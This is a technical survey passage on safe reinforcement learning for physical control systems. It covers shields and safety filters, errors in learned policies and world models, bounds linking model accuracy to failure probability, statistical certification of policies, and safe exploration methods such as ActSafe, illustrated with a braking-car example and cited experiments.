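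Most reinforcement learning algorithms add randomness to the agent's actions during training so that it explores. Near the boundary of the largest safe set, a little randomness can cause a crash. A car 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s has to brake fully for 20 steps in a row. If exploration replaces full braking with weaker braking 1% of the time, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Adding normally distributed noise to the braking command is worse, because about half the commands would then be too weak. The policy without the noise may be safe, and an engineer can switch the noise off after training.

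Approximation error is harder to remove. In practice the policy is a neural network, which can give the wrong output even when the right one is known. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, measured this for two simplified systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One recommends turns, and the other climbs and descents. Dynamic programming had already produced a table with the right advice for every point on a grid of situations. Christensen and colleagues trained networks on the entire table and tested them on the same entries, so the networks only had to reproduce it.

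After 77 hours of network training, the advice for the first system was still wrong for an average of 0.35% of its 2.2 million entries, or about 7,500. After 269 hours, the advice for the second was still wrong for an average of 2.23% of its 36.5 million entries, or about 810,000. Many of these errors may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one.

Christensen and colleagues store the network's errors in a separate lookup table. The system checks the table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed. The table resembles a shield, since it sits outside the network and overrides bad outputs, though it corrects harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. The combined system gives the right advice at every grid point, but real situations usually lie between grid points, and the system rounds them to the nearest one.

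Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whether errors like these could cause collisions. They studied networks that copy an early version of a real collision-avoidance policy for unmanned aircraft, assuming perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They calculated backwards from near collisions to find initial situations that could lead to them. It usually took less than a minute to find a case in which the aircraft came within 500 feet of the intruder at the same altitude. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back.

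Such cases are rare enough for ordinary testing to miss. Bak and Tran found about 17 near collisions in 1.5 million random simulations in which the aircraft flew at the same constant altitude, and an average of 0.07 per 1.5 million when the aircraft started at different altitudes.

Bak and Tran did not test the original table, so the copying may not have caused every case. In some, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast, and an earlier warning might have helped. In another, they suspect the cause was the way the network receives angles. The intruder's bearing passed from −180° to 180° a few seconds before the collision, so a tiny change in direction produced a huge jump in the network's input.

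A larger penalty for failure won't necessarily correct a network's errors. The proof by Massiani and colleagues relies on the penalty lowering the value of irrecoverable states without affecting safe ones. In a neural network, the same weights determine the values of both, so a change to one can alter the other. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't hold in this case and leave open whether any finite penalty is enough.

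A shield that relies on a neural network has the same weakness. But with an exact model, the shield can check a proposed action by simulating it from the current state, as Bastani's shield does. It has to verify only one action at a time, as long as it has a backup policy that works from there, while the policy has to be right in every state it might reach. Bastani's cart and pole stayed safe in long runs only with this check.

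### The safe set inside the policy

Finding the best safe policy requires much of the same information as building a shield. If the car's task is to reach the wall as quickly as possible and stop there, the best safe policy holds its speed until d = v²/(2b) and then brakes fully. The points where it starts to brake form the boundary of the largest safe set.

Massiani and colleagues make this connection exact for value functions. If the penalty is large enough, every safe state has a higher value than every irrecoverable one, so the largest safe set is the set of all states with V(s) ≥ α for some threshold α. An engineer could therefore extract a shield from the policy's value function, at least if that function were exact.

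Small errors in the value function can make the extraction go wrong. Massiani and colleagues calculated value functions for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was a penalty for failure, a penalty of 1 was enough and a threshold of 0 gave the right set. After they added costs for moving fast and using the thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136 and the threshold had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. An error of 0.02 in the value function could then put a state on the wrong side of the threshold.

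A shield avoids this difficulty by calculating safety separately from reward. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) gives a theoretical basis for this separation. It adds log(1 − D) to the reward at each step, where D is 1 if the step causes damage and 0 otherwise, so a harmless step adds 0 and a damaging one adds −∞. The value of any policy is its ordinary expected return plus a barrier term, which is 0 if the policy never causes damage and −∞ if it has any chance of doing so. The barrier term doesn't depend on the reward, and its optimal version identifies every safe stationary policy (one whose choices depend only on the current state).

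Oh and colleagues point out that a safety filter needs to be computed only once for any number of tasks, as long as the dynamics and the failure set don't change. A delivery robot, for example, may have a new destination every day but the same brakes and the same walls. A policy that learns safety through a penalty has to learn it again for each new reward, and may need a different penalty. Reusing the filter is therefore a practical advantage even when every policy could, in principle, learn to be safe by itself.

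### Something missing from the failure set

Suppose an engineer lists hitting the wall as a failure but forgets a glass door in front of it. The model predicts exactly how the car will hit the door, but the policy still drives through it because the training problem doesn't count that as a failure. A perfect shield built from the same list permits it for the same reason.

Oh and colleagues use a single failure set to define both the policy's constraint and the filter's safe actions, so an omission affects both. A shield would help only if someone had written a separate failure set for it and included the door. The protection would then come from that second set, and adding the door to the policy's training problem would work too.

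### Training inside a perfect shield

According to the redundancy argument, a perfect shield is useless for a perfect policy. Conversely, Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect shield can make an ordinary learner safe without lowering the return it can eventually reach. They compare a safety-critical MDP with a filtered MDP. The safety-critical MDP is an ordinary MDP with a failure set, and only policies that never enter that set are allowed. In the filtered MDP, the agent can propose any action a in state s, and a perfect filter φ replaces it with φ(s, a). The reward and next state depend on φ(s, a), so the agent experiences the filter as part of its environment.

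Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts in the largest safe set, and that rewards are bounded. It has three parts:

- The agent never leaves the largest safe set during training, whatever algorithm it uses and however bad its proposals are.
- Any algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary discounted MDPs also converges on the filtered one, under the usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration.
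- If a policy's return in the filtered MDP is within ε of the best possible, the policy and filter together are safe, and their return is within ε of that of the best safe policy.

The first part follows by induction, because the agent starts in the safe set and every filtered action keeps it there. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP with fixed rules and bounded rewards. The third takes more work. The optimal value in the filtered MDP satisfies

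V(s) = max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)]},

while in the safety-critical MDP it satisfies

V(s) = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}.

The filter always outputs a safe action and leaves safe proposals unchanged, so as a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options, and since γ is less than 1, they have the same unique bounded solution. A filtered policy also earns the same return in both problems because it carries out the same actions, so if it falls short of the optimum by ε in one, it falls short by ε in the other.

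The proof depends on the filter being as permissive as possible. A filter that also blocks some safe actions leaves fewer actions available in the first equation, and the best safe policy may need one of the blocked actions.

#### Why the policy still needs the filter

The theorem guarantees the safety of the policy and filter together, not of the policy alone. In the example of the car that has to reach the wall as quickly as possible, with a top speed of 10 m/s, a policy that always proposes top speed is optimal in the filtered MDP. The filter takes over 10 metres from the wall and brakes the car to a stop at the wall. Without the filter, the same policy hits the wall at 10 m/s. A policy that had learned to brake by itself would get exactly the same reward in training, so training does not favour it.

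*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe proposals can lead to the same replacement, which the paper calls action aliasing. When the car is 10 metres away at 10 m/s, the filter replaces every proposal from full throttle to moderate braking with full braking. An accurate critic gives all of these proposals the same value, so the gradient that should improve the policy is zero.

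They illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor. When trained without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe, after 50 updates. When trained with the filter in the environment, it settled on an unsafe action, which the filter replaced with a safe action that wasn't the best one. Aliasing can therefore leave the policy unsafe without the filter and also keep training from reaching the optimum that the theorem of Oh and colleagues describes.

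A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, usually w‖a − φ(s, a)‖², where w scales the penalty. Moderate braking then incurs a smaller penalty than full throttle, and the gradient points towards full braking. The penalty teaches the policy to propose safe actions, which should make the filter less necessary, but it also changes the training objective.

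#### Experiments with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using its Car robot, which has two driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. In the Goal task, the robot has to reach a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

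They compared two filters that used the same learned backup policy. The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car could still avoid failure. The rollout-based filter worked like Bastani's shield, simulating up to 100 steps of the backup policy and requiring the car to come safely to a near standstill. This filter is a good test of the theorem because it ran its checks in the simulator itself, so its model was exact.

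The rollout-based filter allowed no violations in either task with any seed. The value-based filter allowed some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in the neural network. Both baselines had more violations. One was SAC without a filter, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and the other was CPO, an algorithm for expected-cost constraints.

| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
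|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | About the same as SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC and CPO | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| SAC alone | More than CPO on Circle, fewer on Goal | Baseline | Baseline |
| CPO | More than SAC on Goal, fewer on Circle | Lower at first; similar after longer training | Very low at first; similar after longer training |

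The rollout-based filter also made learning faster on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that this task rewards speed near the wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes much of its experience on crashes. The filter made less difference on Goal, where the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

The comparison with CPO is not quite even. CPO's networks had 64 units per layer, while the other methods' networks had 256. The violation counts also cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. Training the backup policy and the safety estimate took another two million steps in the simulator.

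The results also give some support to the redundancy argument. SAC without a filter had fewer and fewer new violations as training went on, so its policy was learning to be safe, though it had to crash many times first.

### When the shield's estimate of risk is wrong

A perfect filter requires the exact largest safe set. Oh and colleagues note that standard numerical methods can compute this set for at most about six continuous state variables. Larger problems need approximations, even with an exact model. In *PROSH*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) work out how much safety remains when the shield's risk estimate is imperfect. Their method, ProSh, is model-free and enforces a constraint on expected cost.

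ProSh gives the agent a budget of expected future cost, which it updates at every step. A backup critic estimates Q_b(s, a), the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. If the policy's proposed mix of actions has an expected cost above the budget under these estimates, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action with the lowest estimate to meet the budget, instead of blocking actions outright.

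In the budget example from earlier in this section, suppose the policy wants to be reckless 4% of the time, with a budget of 0.01 failures. The shield replaces the policy's choice with the careful approach with probability

λ = (0.04 − 0.01)/0.04 = 0.75.

The agent is then reckless in 0.25 × 4% = 1% of episodes, exactly what the budget allows. A conventional shield would never let it be reckless, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues regard as a flaw when the problem permits some cost.

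Their main safety result is a bound on the expected discounted cost:

C ≤ x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ_c).

Here x₀ is the initial budget, Δ is the backup critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. The constants differ slightly between the paper's main text and its appendix. The bound doesn't depend on the policy's quality, so it also holds for an untrained policy if the critic is already accurate.

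Small errors can still use up a small budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use γ_c = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the second term 400Δ. An error of 0.01 could then add 4 to the expected cost, which may be tolerable with a budget of 10. With a budget of 0.01 failures, the critic's error would have to be below 0.000025 to guarantee an expected cost under twice the budget. The bound also covers only the average cost, so the hard constraint is no longer guaranteed once the estimate is imperfect.

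Exploration weakens the guarantee further. If the agent replaces the shielded policy with an arbitrary one with probability ξ at each step, the expected cost rises by at most

ξc_max/[(1 − γ_c)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ_c)],

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. For ξ = 0.01 and c_max = 1, this is about 134, when the highest possible discounted cost is 200. The algorithm they ran also adds normally distributed noise to every action, which doesn't fit the theorem's assumption of occasional replacement. Their proof that the shield preserves the best achievable return covers only deterministic environments.

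The experimental results were better than these worst-case bounds. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. The cost budget was 5 on two Goal tasks and 10 on the others. ProSh stayed within budget throughout training on two running tasks with a speed limit, and after a short initial period on two Circle tasks. On the Goal tasks, its average cost was below the budget, but some runs exceeded it. The two methods that combined TD3, the algorithm ProSh builds on, with a Lagrange multiplier but no shield exceeded the budget on most tasks. CPO earned more reward than ProSh on the Goal tasks, but its cost was higher. PPO-Saute, which tracks the remaining budget without a shield, was the only method that stayed safe on all six tasks, but it earned almost no reward on the Goal tasks.

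## How accurate must the model be before the policy can be trusted alone?

The case for dropping the shield depended on the model being exact, but learned models always contain some error. A policy can tolerate less of this error the closer it operates to danger.

### A car with weaker brakes than predicted

Suppose the model predicts that full braking slows the car by 5 m/s², but the road is wet and the true figure is 4 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10. A policy that is optimal in the model holds its speed until the wall is 10 metres away. It therefore brakes 2.5 metres too late and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

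Much smaller errors also cause a crash. If the true braking is weaker than predicted by a fraction η, a car that brakes at the last moment the model allows will hit the wall at √η times its original speed. A 20% error gives the 4.5 m/s above, and with a 1% error the car still hits the wall at 1 m/s. If the true braking is stronger than predicted, the car does not crash. On a road that allowed 6 m/s², it would stop 1.7 metres short of the wall.

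The error in the model's predicted stopping distance must be smaller than the policy's safety margin. If a car's predicted and true stopping distances are both under 15 metres, a policy that starts braking 15 metres from an obstacle is safe despite the error. But braking earlier makes the car arrive later, so training for faster arrival removes that margin. An optimal policy has no margin when it earns more reward by getting closer to the hazard. On tasks where the best route stays far from any hazard, the same model error may not matter.

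*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports how far a drone intruded into obstacles in two simulators. In the simulator used for training, the deepest intrusion averaged 0.1 mm per flight. In a second simulator with more detailed dynamics, the average rose to 18.8 mm and the worst case was 97.1 mm. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate.

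*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Policies trained with domain randomisation, which uses many versions of a simulator with different physical parameters, met the cost limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real machines, and the car often overshot its target. The SPiDR method also adds a cost wherever the versions predict different next states. Its policies met the limit on both machines, in five trials with the car and ten with the robot. The car drove more slowly but performed better, because it stopped overshooting.

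### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose the car's model is exact except for hard braking on wet roads. At ten decisions a second, it mispredicts the speed by 0.1 m/s on each such step. Whether this model counts as accurate depends on the measure:

- **Average one-step error.** If one in every 100 recorded steps is hard braking in the wet, the average error on the data is only 0.001 m/s.
- **Error in the states the policy visits.** If the policy brakes hard in the wet for 20 of every 200 steps, its average error is 0.01 m/s.
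- **Error near the boundary of the largest safe set.** On a wet road the car has to brake hard there, so the error is the full 0.1 m/s.
- **Calibrated uncertainty.** A model that predicts a range of 4 to 6 m/s² is no more precise, but the range contains the truth. A policy that plans for 4 m/s² starts braking at 12.5 metres and stops in time.

A model's average error on the data is a poor guide to safety because it depends on which situations the data contain. For an expected-cost constraint, the error in the states the policy visits matters because it limits how far the predicted cost can be from the real cost. For a hard constraint, the error near the boundary of the safe region matters because a slightly wrong prediction there can make an unsafe action look safe. Calibrated uncertainty estimates can protect the system even when errors are large, but wide uncertainty ranges make the policy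 cautious.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) showed that better one-step predictions don't always lead to better control. *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with a real drone that tilts a beam to roll a ball along it. The study compared two learned corrections to a physics model. A general neural network had the lower prediction error on recorded data, but a simpler correction for slope and friction gave more accurate and reliable control of the ball. One likely reason is that the controller relies on how predictions change with its commands, which the average error does not measure.

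### From one-step error to the probability of failure

A bound on the model's one-step error gives a bound on the error in its predicted probability of failure. The one-step error is at most ε if, for every state and action, the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

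Imagine running the model and the real system side by side, with the same policy and starting state. Their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they are in the same state, the same is true of the next step, so they stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^H. One can fail without the other only if they have separated. Therefore

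|P_real(failure) − P_model(failure)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^H ≤ Hε.

For 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving, ε = 0.001 gives Hε = 1, a bound that allows any failure rate. The sharper form gives 0.63, which is hardly more useful. With ε = 0.00001, both forms give about 0.01, so a policy that never fails in the model would fail in at most 1% of real runs. Goodall and Belardinelli's accuracy condition for their shield follows the same logic.

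The corresponding result for returns is the simulation lemma. For rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts exactly, it bounds the error in a policy's expected return:

|V_real − V_model| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

It applies equally to expected discounted cost. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. The bound is 9.9 for ε = 0.001 and 198 for ε = 0.02, which is more than two returns can ever differ. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof counts a further ε of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They track how much the two distributions still overlap and obtain

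|V_real − V_model| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

which gives 9.0 and 66 for the same two cases.

#### Why these are worst cases

Both bounds assume the largest error at every step and the worst consequence each time. In practice, most mispredictions are harmless, such as a car ending up a centimetre to the left of where the model predicted. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the largest error over all states and actions is hard to assess, because training measures error only on the data.

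However, the worst case can happen. Suppose the brakes work in all the data, but in reality a fault causes a crash with probability ε at each step. The model predicts no failures, while the real probability of a crash within H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^H. With no time limit, a crash is certain for any ε above zero. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) describes the same problem in formal verification, where closeness at each step bounds the difference over a finite horizon but not over an unlimited one.

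Total variation also suits some models badly. If the model predicts a speed of exactly 9.5 m/s and the true speed is exactly 9.6 m/s, the distance is 1, the maximum. It would still be 1 if the true speed were 9.5001 m/s. SPiDR's analysis therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted probability would have to move to match the true distribution. The real expected cost is then at most the simulated cost plus

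γL/(1 − γ) × the average distance over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation.

Here L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between nearby states. The bound depends on the states the policy visits, so the model can be inaccurate elsewhere. But the bound requires a finite L, and the braking car has none if a crash is assigned a cost of 1. The car may stop in time from one position, with zero cost, but crash if it starts braking a millimetre closer. Randomness in the dynamics can smooth out this jump in cost, but L may still be very large.

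### Why small errors grow and persist

#### Compounding error

After a tenth of a second of braking on the wet road, the model's predicted position is wrong by only 5 mm. After two seconds, the car has stopped after 10 metres in the model's prediction, but the real car has travelled 12 metres, if the road is clear, and is still moving at 2 m/s. The position error has grown 400-fold in 20 steps because every error in speed adds to later errors in position.

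In general, suppose each prediction adds an error of at most δ and the dynamics multiply any existing error by at most K. After H steps, the error is at most

δ(1 + K + K² + … + K^(H−1)).

Over 30 steps this is 30δ for K = 1 and about 164δ for K = 1.1. For K = 0.9 it never exceeds 10δ, because the system's dynamics remove most of the earlier error.

In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of world model on simple physical systems. One, MoSim, had relatively low error over short horizons, but its error grew exponentially as the horizon increased. They attribute this to MoSim predicting each state only from the previous one. A model with low short-term error can therefore still be unsuitable for long rollouts.

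Better model designs slow the growth of error. In tests of quadrotor models in *SkyJEPA* (2026), the new model's error grew by about 0.06 per step around step 30, compared with 0.14 for the model it was meant to improve on. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that normalising the network's internal values greatly reduces compounding error, and recommends ensembles of 100 models instead of the usual five or so. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known remedy eliminates compounding error.

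#### Distribution shift

A model is trained on the states that earlier policies visited, but the new policy visits different ones. *When to Update Your Model* (Ji, Luo et al., 2022) describes learned models as accurate only locally for this reason. Offline training makes the problem worse because it favours policies whose performance the model overestimates.

The shift also affects calibration. Suppose recorded drivers brake gently, and conformal prediction shows that the model's stopping distances are right to within half a metre 95% of the time. This margin may not hold for a new policy that brakes as hard as possible. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) shows formally that an error margin is valid for the policy that gathered the calibration data, and that the next policy needs an extra allowance for how much its behaviour differs.

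#### Hidden parameters

More data does not always help. Suppose half the recorded driving was on dry roads with a braking rate of 6 m/s² and half was on wet roads with 4 m/s², and the state doesn't include friction. A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 5 m/s², which is too low for dry roads and too high for wet ones. Disagreement within an ensemble may not reveal this error, since its members can share it. SPiDR's disagreement measure can, since it compares simulators with different friction values.

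Another approach is to estimate the hidden parameter from real experience. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that the expected cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times the size of the error in this estimate. For the car, a short test of the brakes could therefore be more useful than many hours of recorded driving on other roads.

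A model can also predict a range of possible next states. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg off a spatula without knowing how much oil is on it. They use conformal prediction to set the range of plausible next latent states and choose actions that work even in the worst of them. On a real robot arm with a shield, this reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

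### How wrong are current world models?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video of 200 simulated tasks. They found three kinds of error, all concentrated where data were scarce:

- The model can turn an unfamiliar scene into a familiar one. It might put the agent and the goal in a new maze in the right places, but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
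- It can ignore the action, so that braking and accelerating lead to nearly the same predicted future.
- It can predict impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

On ten tasks that were not in the training data, the predicted video had about 17 times the squared pixel error of repeating the last real frame, a 12-decibel difference. Giving the model the wrong actions raised its one-step error by only 12%, so its predictions depended little on the actions.

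Fine-tuning on only 50 trajectories of human play per task fixed much of this. The model's predictions were then 3.9 decibels better than repeating the last frame, and giving it the wrong actions now more than doubled the error.

More accurate video prediction did not always improve control. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the model on trajectories in which the agent did nothing, its predictions went from 12.5 decibels worse than repeating a frame to 0.7 decibels better. Yet the score of a planner using the model fell from 0.28 to 0.16, compared with 0.12 for a random policy. The model could learn from the new data what the scenes looked like, but not what actions do in them. These scores are rough because they come from only three episodes per task.

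Hansen and Wang also found three signals that can warn of prediction errors at run time, each with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the actual error. One measures how much predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise. These signals help find doubtful predictions, but they aren't calibrated because they don't give a range that contains the true outcome. The tests used simulated tasks and a fairly small model, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results apply to larger models or real robots.

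#### Errors in the optimistic direction

World models for robot arms tend to overestimate success. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that a baseline model's predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, often because the model showed a completed grasp when the real attempt failed. Training on alternative actions and their outcomes reduced the error to 7.1 points. That is still far too large to confirm that a policy fails in less than 1% of runs.

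*GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two world models overestimated success especially for weaker policies, where an accurate warning would be most useful. This made good and bad policies look more alike. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a similar error in Wan 2.2, the video generator that SafeDojo fine-tunes. Given an instruction that described a robot failing to lift a milk carton, Wan 2.2 generated a video of the robot succeeding, probably because the training data contained mostly successes.

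Making a model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) trained a model with every altered replay labelled as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but it also gave low values to successful actions. The gap between its values for successes and failures was 0.10, compared with 0.28 for a model trained with verified outcomes. A policy trained with the more pessimistic model might avoid safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

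### Can anyone certify the accuracy in advance?

Certifying the model directly would take an enormous amount of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a single transition probability to within 0.00001 with 95% confidence requires about 18 billion samples of the same action in the same state. If a dangerous outcome never occurs, about 300,000 samples are enough to show that its probability is below 0.00001. But the sampling would have to be repeated for every relevant pair of state and action.

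Testing the finished policy takes much less work. If it completes 299 independent runs without failure, its probability of failure per run is below 1% with 95% confidence. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a general version of this calculation, in which the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution after N runs with k failures. The paper applies it to policies with shields, but the calculation works for any fixed policy. The test runs have to match the conditions of use, and an unsafe policy may crash during testing.

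*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that tests a new policy before running it, using data from a policy that is already operating safely. If the old policy brakes hard 25% of the time in some state and the new one would do so 50% of the time, costs that follow hard braking in that state count double. Weighting each trajectory's cost by the product of these ratios gives an estimate of the new policy's expected cost. Dejavu deploys the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on that expected cost is below the limit.

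The accuracy of the simulator doesn't affect this guarantee, but a policy trained in a poor simulator is more likely to fail the test or to need more data to pass. Dejavu divides the allowed risk of error among all its tests, so the guarantee covers an unlimited series of policy updates. In experiments on three simulated benchmarks, Tangri and Calliess allowed a 10% chance that any deployed policy would exceed the cost limit. Dejavu stayed within that 10% and earned more reward than SPiDR and another method that stayed safe. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

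The new policy has to stay close to the old one. If it is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each action in a 100-step trajectory, the combined weight is about 131, and a few trajectories dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore assumes a known cap on the weights. Even with a cap of 10, it can need a lot of data. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99, the limit on expected discounted cost is 1, and the new policy's true cost is 0.5. Tangri and Calliess's lower bound then implies that a test with a 5% error rate needs at least 12,000 trajectories on average.

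The certificate also covers only expected cost, so it can't show that the policy satisfies a hard constraint. It holds only if the real dynamics stay fixed, so a policy certified on dry roads would need a new test before driving on wet ones.

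## What keeps the agent safe while the model is still being learned?

Dejavu can certify a new policy because a safe one is already running. At the start of online training, there is no safe policy and almost no data. The model needs data on hard braking at high speed close to the wall to predict the last moment at which the car can brake, but collecting those data without crashing already requires that prediction.

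A policy that relies on its model for safety has no protection while that model is still being learned. SMBPO begins by taking random actions, and SPOWL can violate constraints early in training. *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* reports that policies from constrained model-based methods often fail to meet strict safety requirements during learning, and adds safety filters as a backup. But a filter also needs a model. AMBS had to learn its own, and still had thousands of violations during training.

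An agent with no prior knowledge can't be sure of staying safe while it learns the model. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2024) calls the theoretical study of safe exploration without assumptions about the system "an ill-posed problem". Most methods therefore start from a behaviour or region that is known to be safe. They also assume that data from safe states help predict what happens in dangerous ones. For example, a car can test its brakes on an empty road, 50 metres from a wall, and learn roughly how it would stop at the wall, unless the road there is icy.

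### Error bars from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a model that attaches an error bar to every prediction. It starts from an assumption, called the kernel, about how strongly the outputs for two inputs are related. A common kernel gives two inputs at distance r a correlation of

ρ = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length scale. After one accurate measurement, the standard deviation of a prediction at distance r is α√(1 − ρ²), where α is the standard deviation before any data.

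Suppose the car's braking rate varies with speed, α is 1 m/s², ℓ is 5 m/s, and the car tests its brakes once at 5 m/s. The standard deviation is then 0.2 m/s² at 6 m/s and 0.8 m/s² at 10 m/s. At 20 m/s it is still almost 1 m/s², so the test doesn't help at that speed.

The same calculation applies to position. If the data suggest that position hardly affects braking, the fitted length scale for position becomes long, and tests far from the wall narrow the error bars next to it. A Gaussian process can therefore have narrow error bars for dangerous states that the agent has never visited. If the true dynamics are smooth enough for the kernel, theorems guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the dynamics lie within a certain multiple of the error bars everywhere. This supplies the calibrated model that Thomas and colleagues had to assume. An unexpected patch of ice would break the smoothness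 condition without widening the error bars.

### Exploring from a set of safe policies

ActSafe uses these error bars to keep the policy safe without a shield. It needs at least one policy that already meets the cost limit, which could come from a simulator or demonstrations. It also assumes smooth dynamics, a known cost function and normally distributed noise.

ActSafe keeps a set of permitted policies and enlarges it gradually. A new policy π joins the set if the set already contains a policy π′ with

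P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

Here P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any dynamics model within the error bars, D(π, π′) is an upper bound on the cost that switching from π′ to π could add, and d is the cost limit.

For a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe ignores the task and runs the permitted policies that lead through the most uncertain states. The new data narrow the error bars, which lowers P and so permits more policies. ActSafe then switches to maximising reward.

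Suppose the car could have any braking rate between 3 and 7 m/s². Its stopping distance from 10 m/s could be as long as 16.7 metres, so a policy that brakes 17 metres from the wall is safe in every plausible model. Running that policy might narrow the range to 4.5 to 5.5 m/s². The longest plausible stopping distance is then 11.1 metres, so a policy that brakes 12 metres from the wall is also safe in every plausible model, even though the car has never tried it.

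An agent that only maximises reward may never run such a test. It can keep repeating the best policy in its initial set even if a much better one lies just outside that set.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit, starting with the first episode. They also prove that ActSafe comes within ε of the best return among the policies it can reach by enlarging its set of safe policies. The number of episodes that guarantees this return grows at least as fast as T⁶/ε², where T is the length of an episode, so doubling T multiplies the number by at least 64.

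The theorem doesn't extend to a hard constraint. Normally distributed noise has some chance of pushing the system into any region, so no policy can make the expected cost exactly zero.

#### Experiments

As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. It explored for ten episodes without violating the safety constraints. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the model's uncertainty violated them, as did OPAX, an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution left it with a lower final reward than either.

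For camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of world models and measures uncertainty by their disagreement. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep a randomly initialized network safe, they gave every method a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total data, in which violations didn't count. After that, ActSafe had far lower constraint costs than LAMBDA on Safety Gym tasks and slightly lower returns. The warm-up stands in for data collected under supervision, so these results show that ActSafe can stay fairly safe once it has a usable model, but not that it can acquire that model safely.

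In a task where the cart had to swing up its pole and was rarely rewarded, an agent that explored with random actions failed to learn a good enough model, even though it ignored safety while exploring.

#### Earlier and later versions of the idea

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues published a model-based method that treats safety as stability. It uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must keep decreasing, so that the system can't leave a safe region. According to As and colleagues, the method has strong theoretical guarantees but assumes access to a simulator, which an agent learning online doesn't have. Later methods adjusted a policy's parameters directly and worked on real machines, but only for simple controllers with a few parameters.

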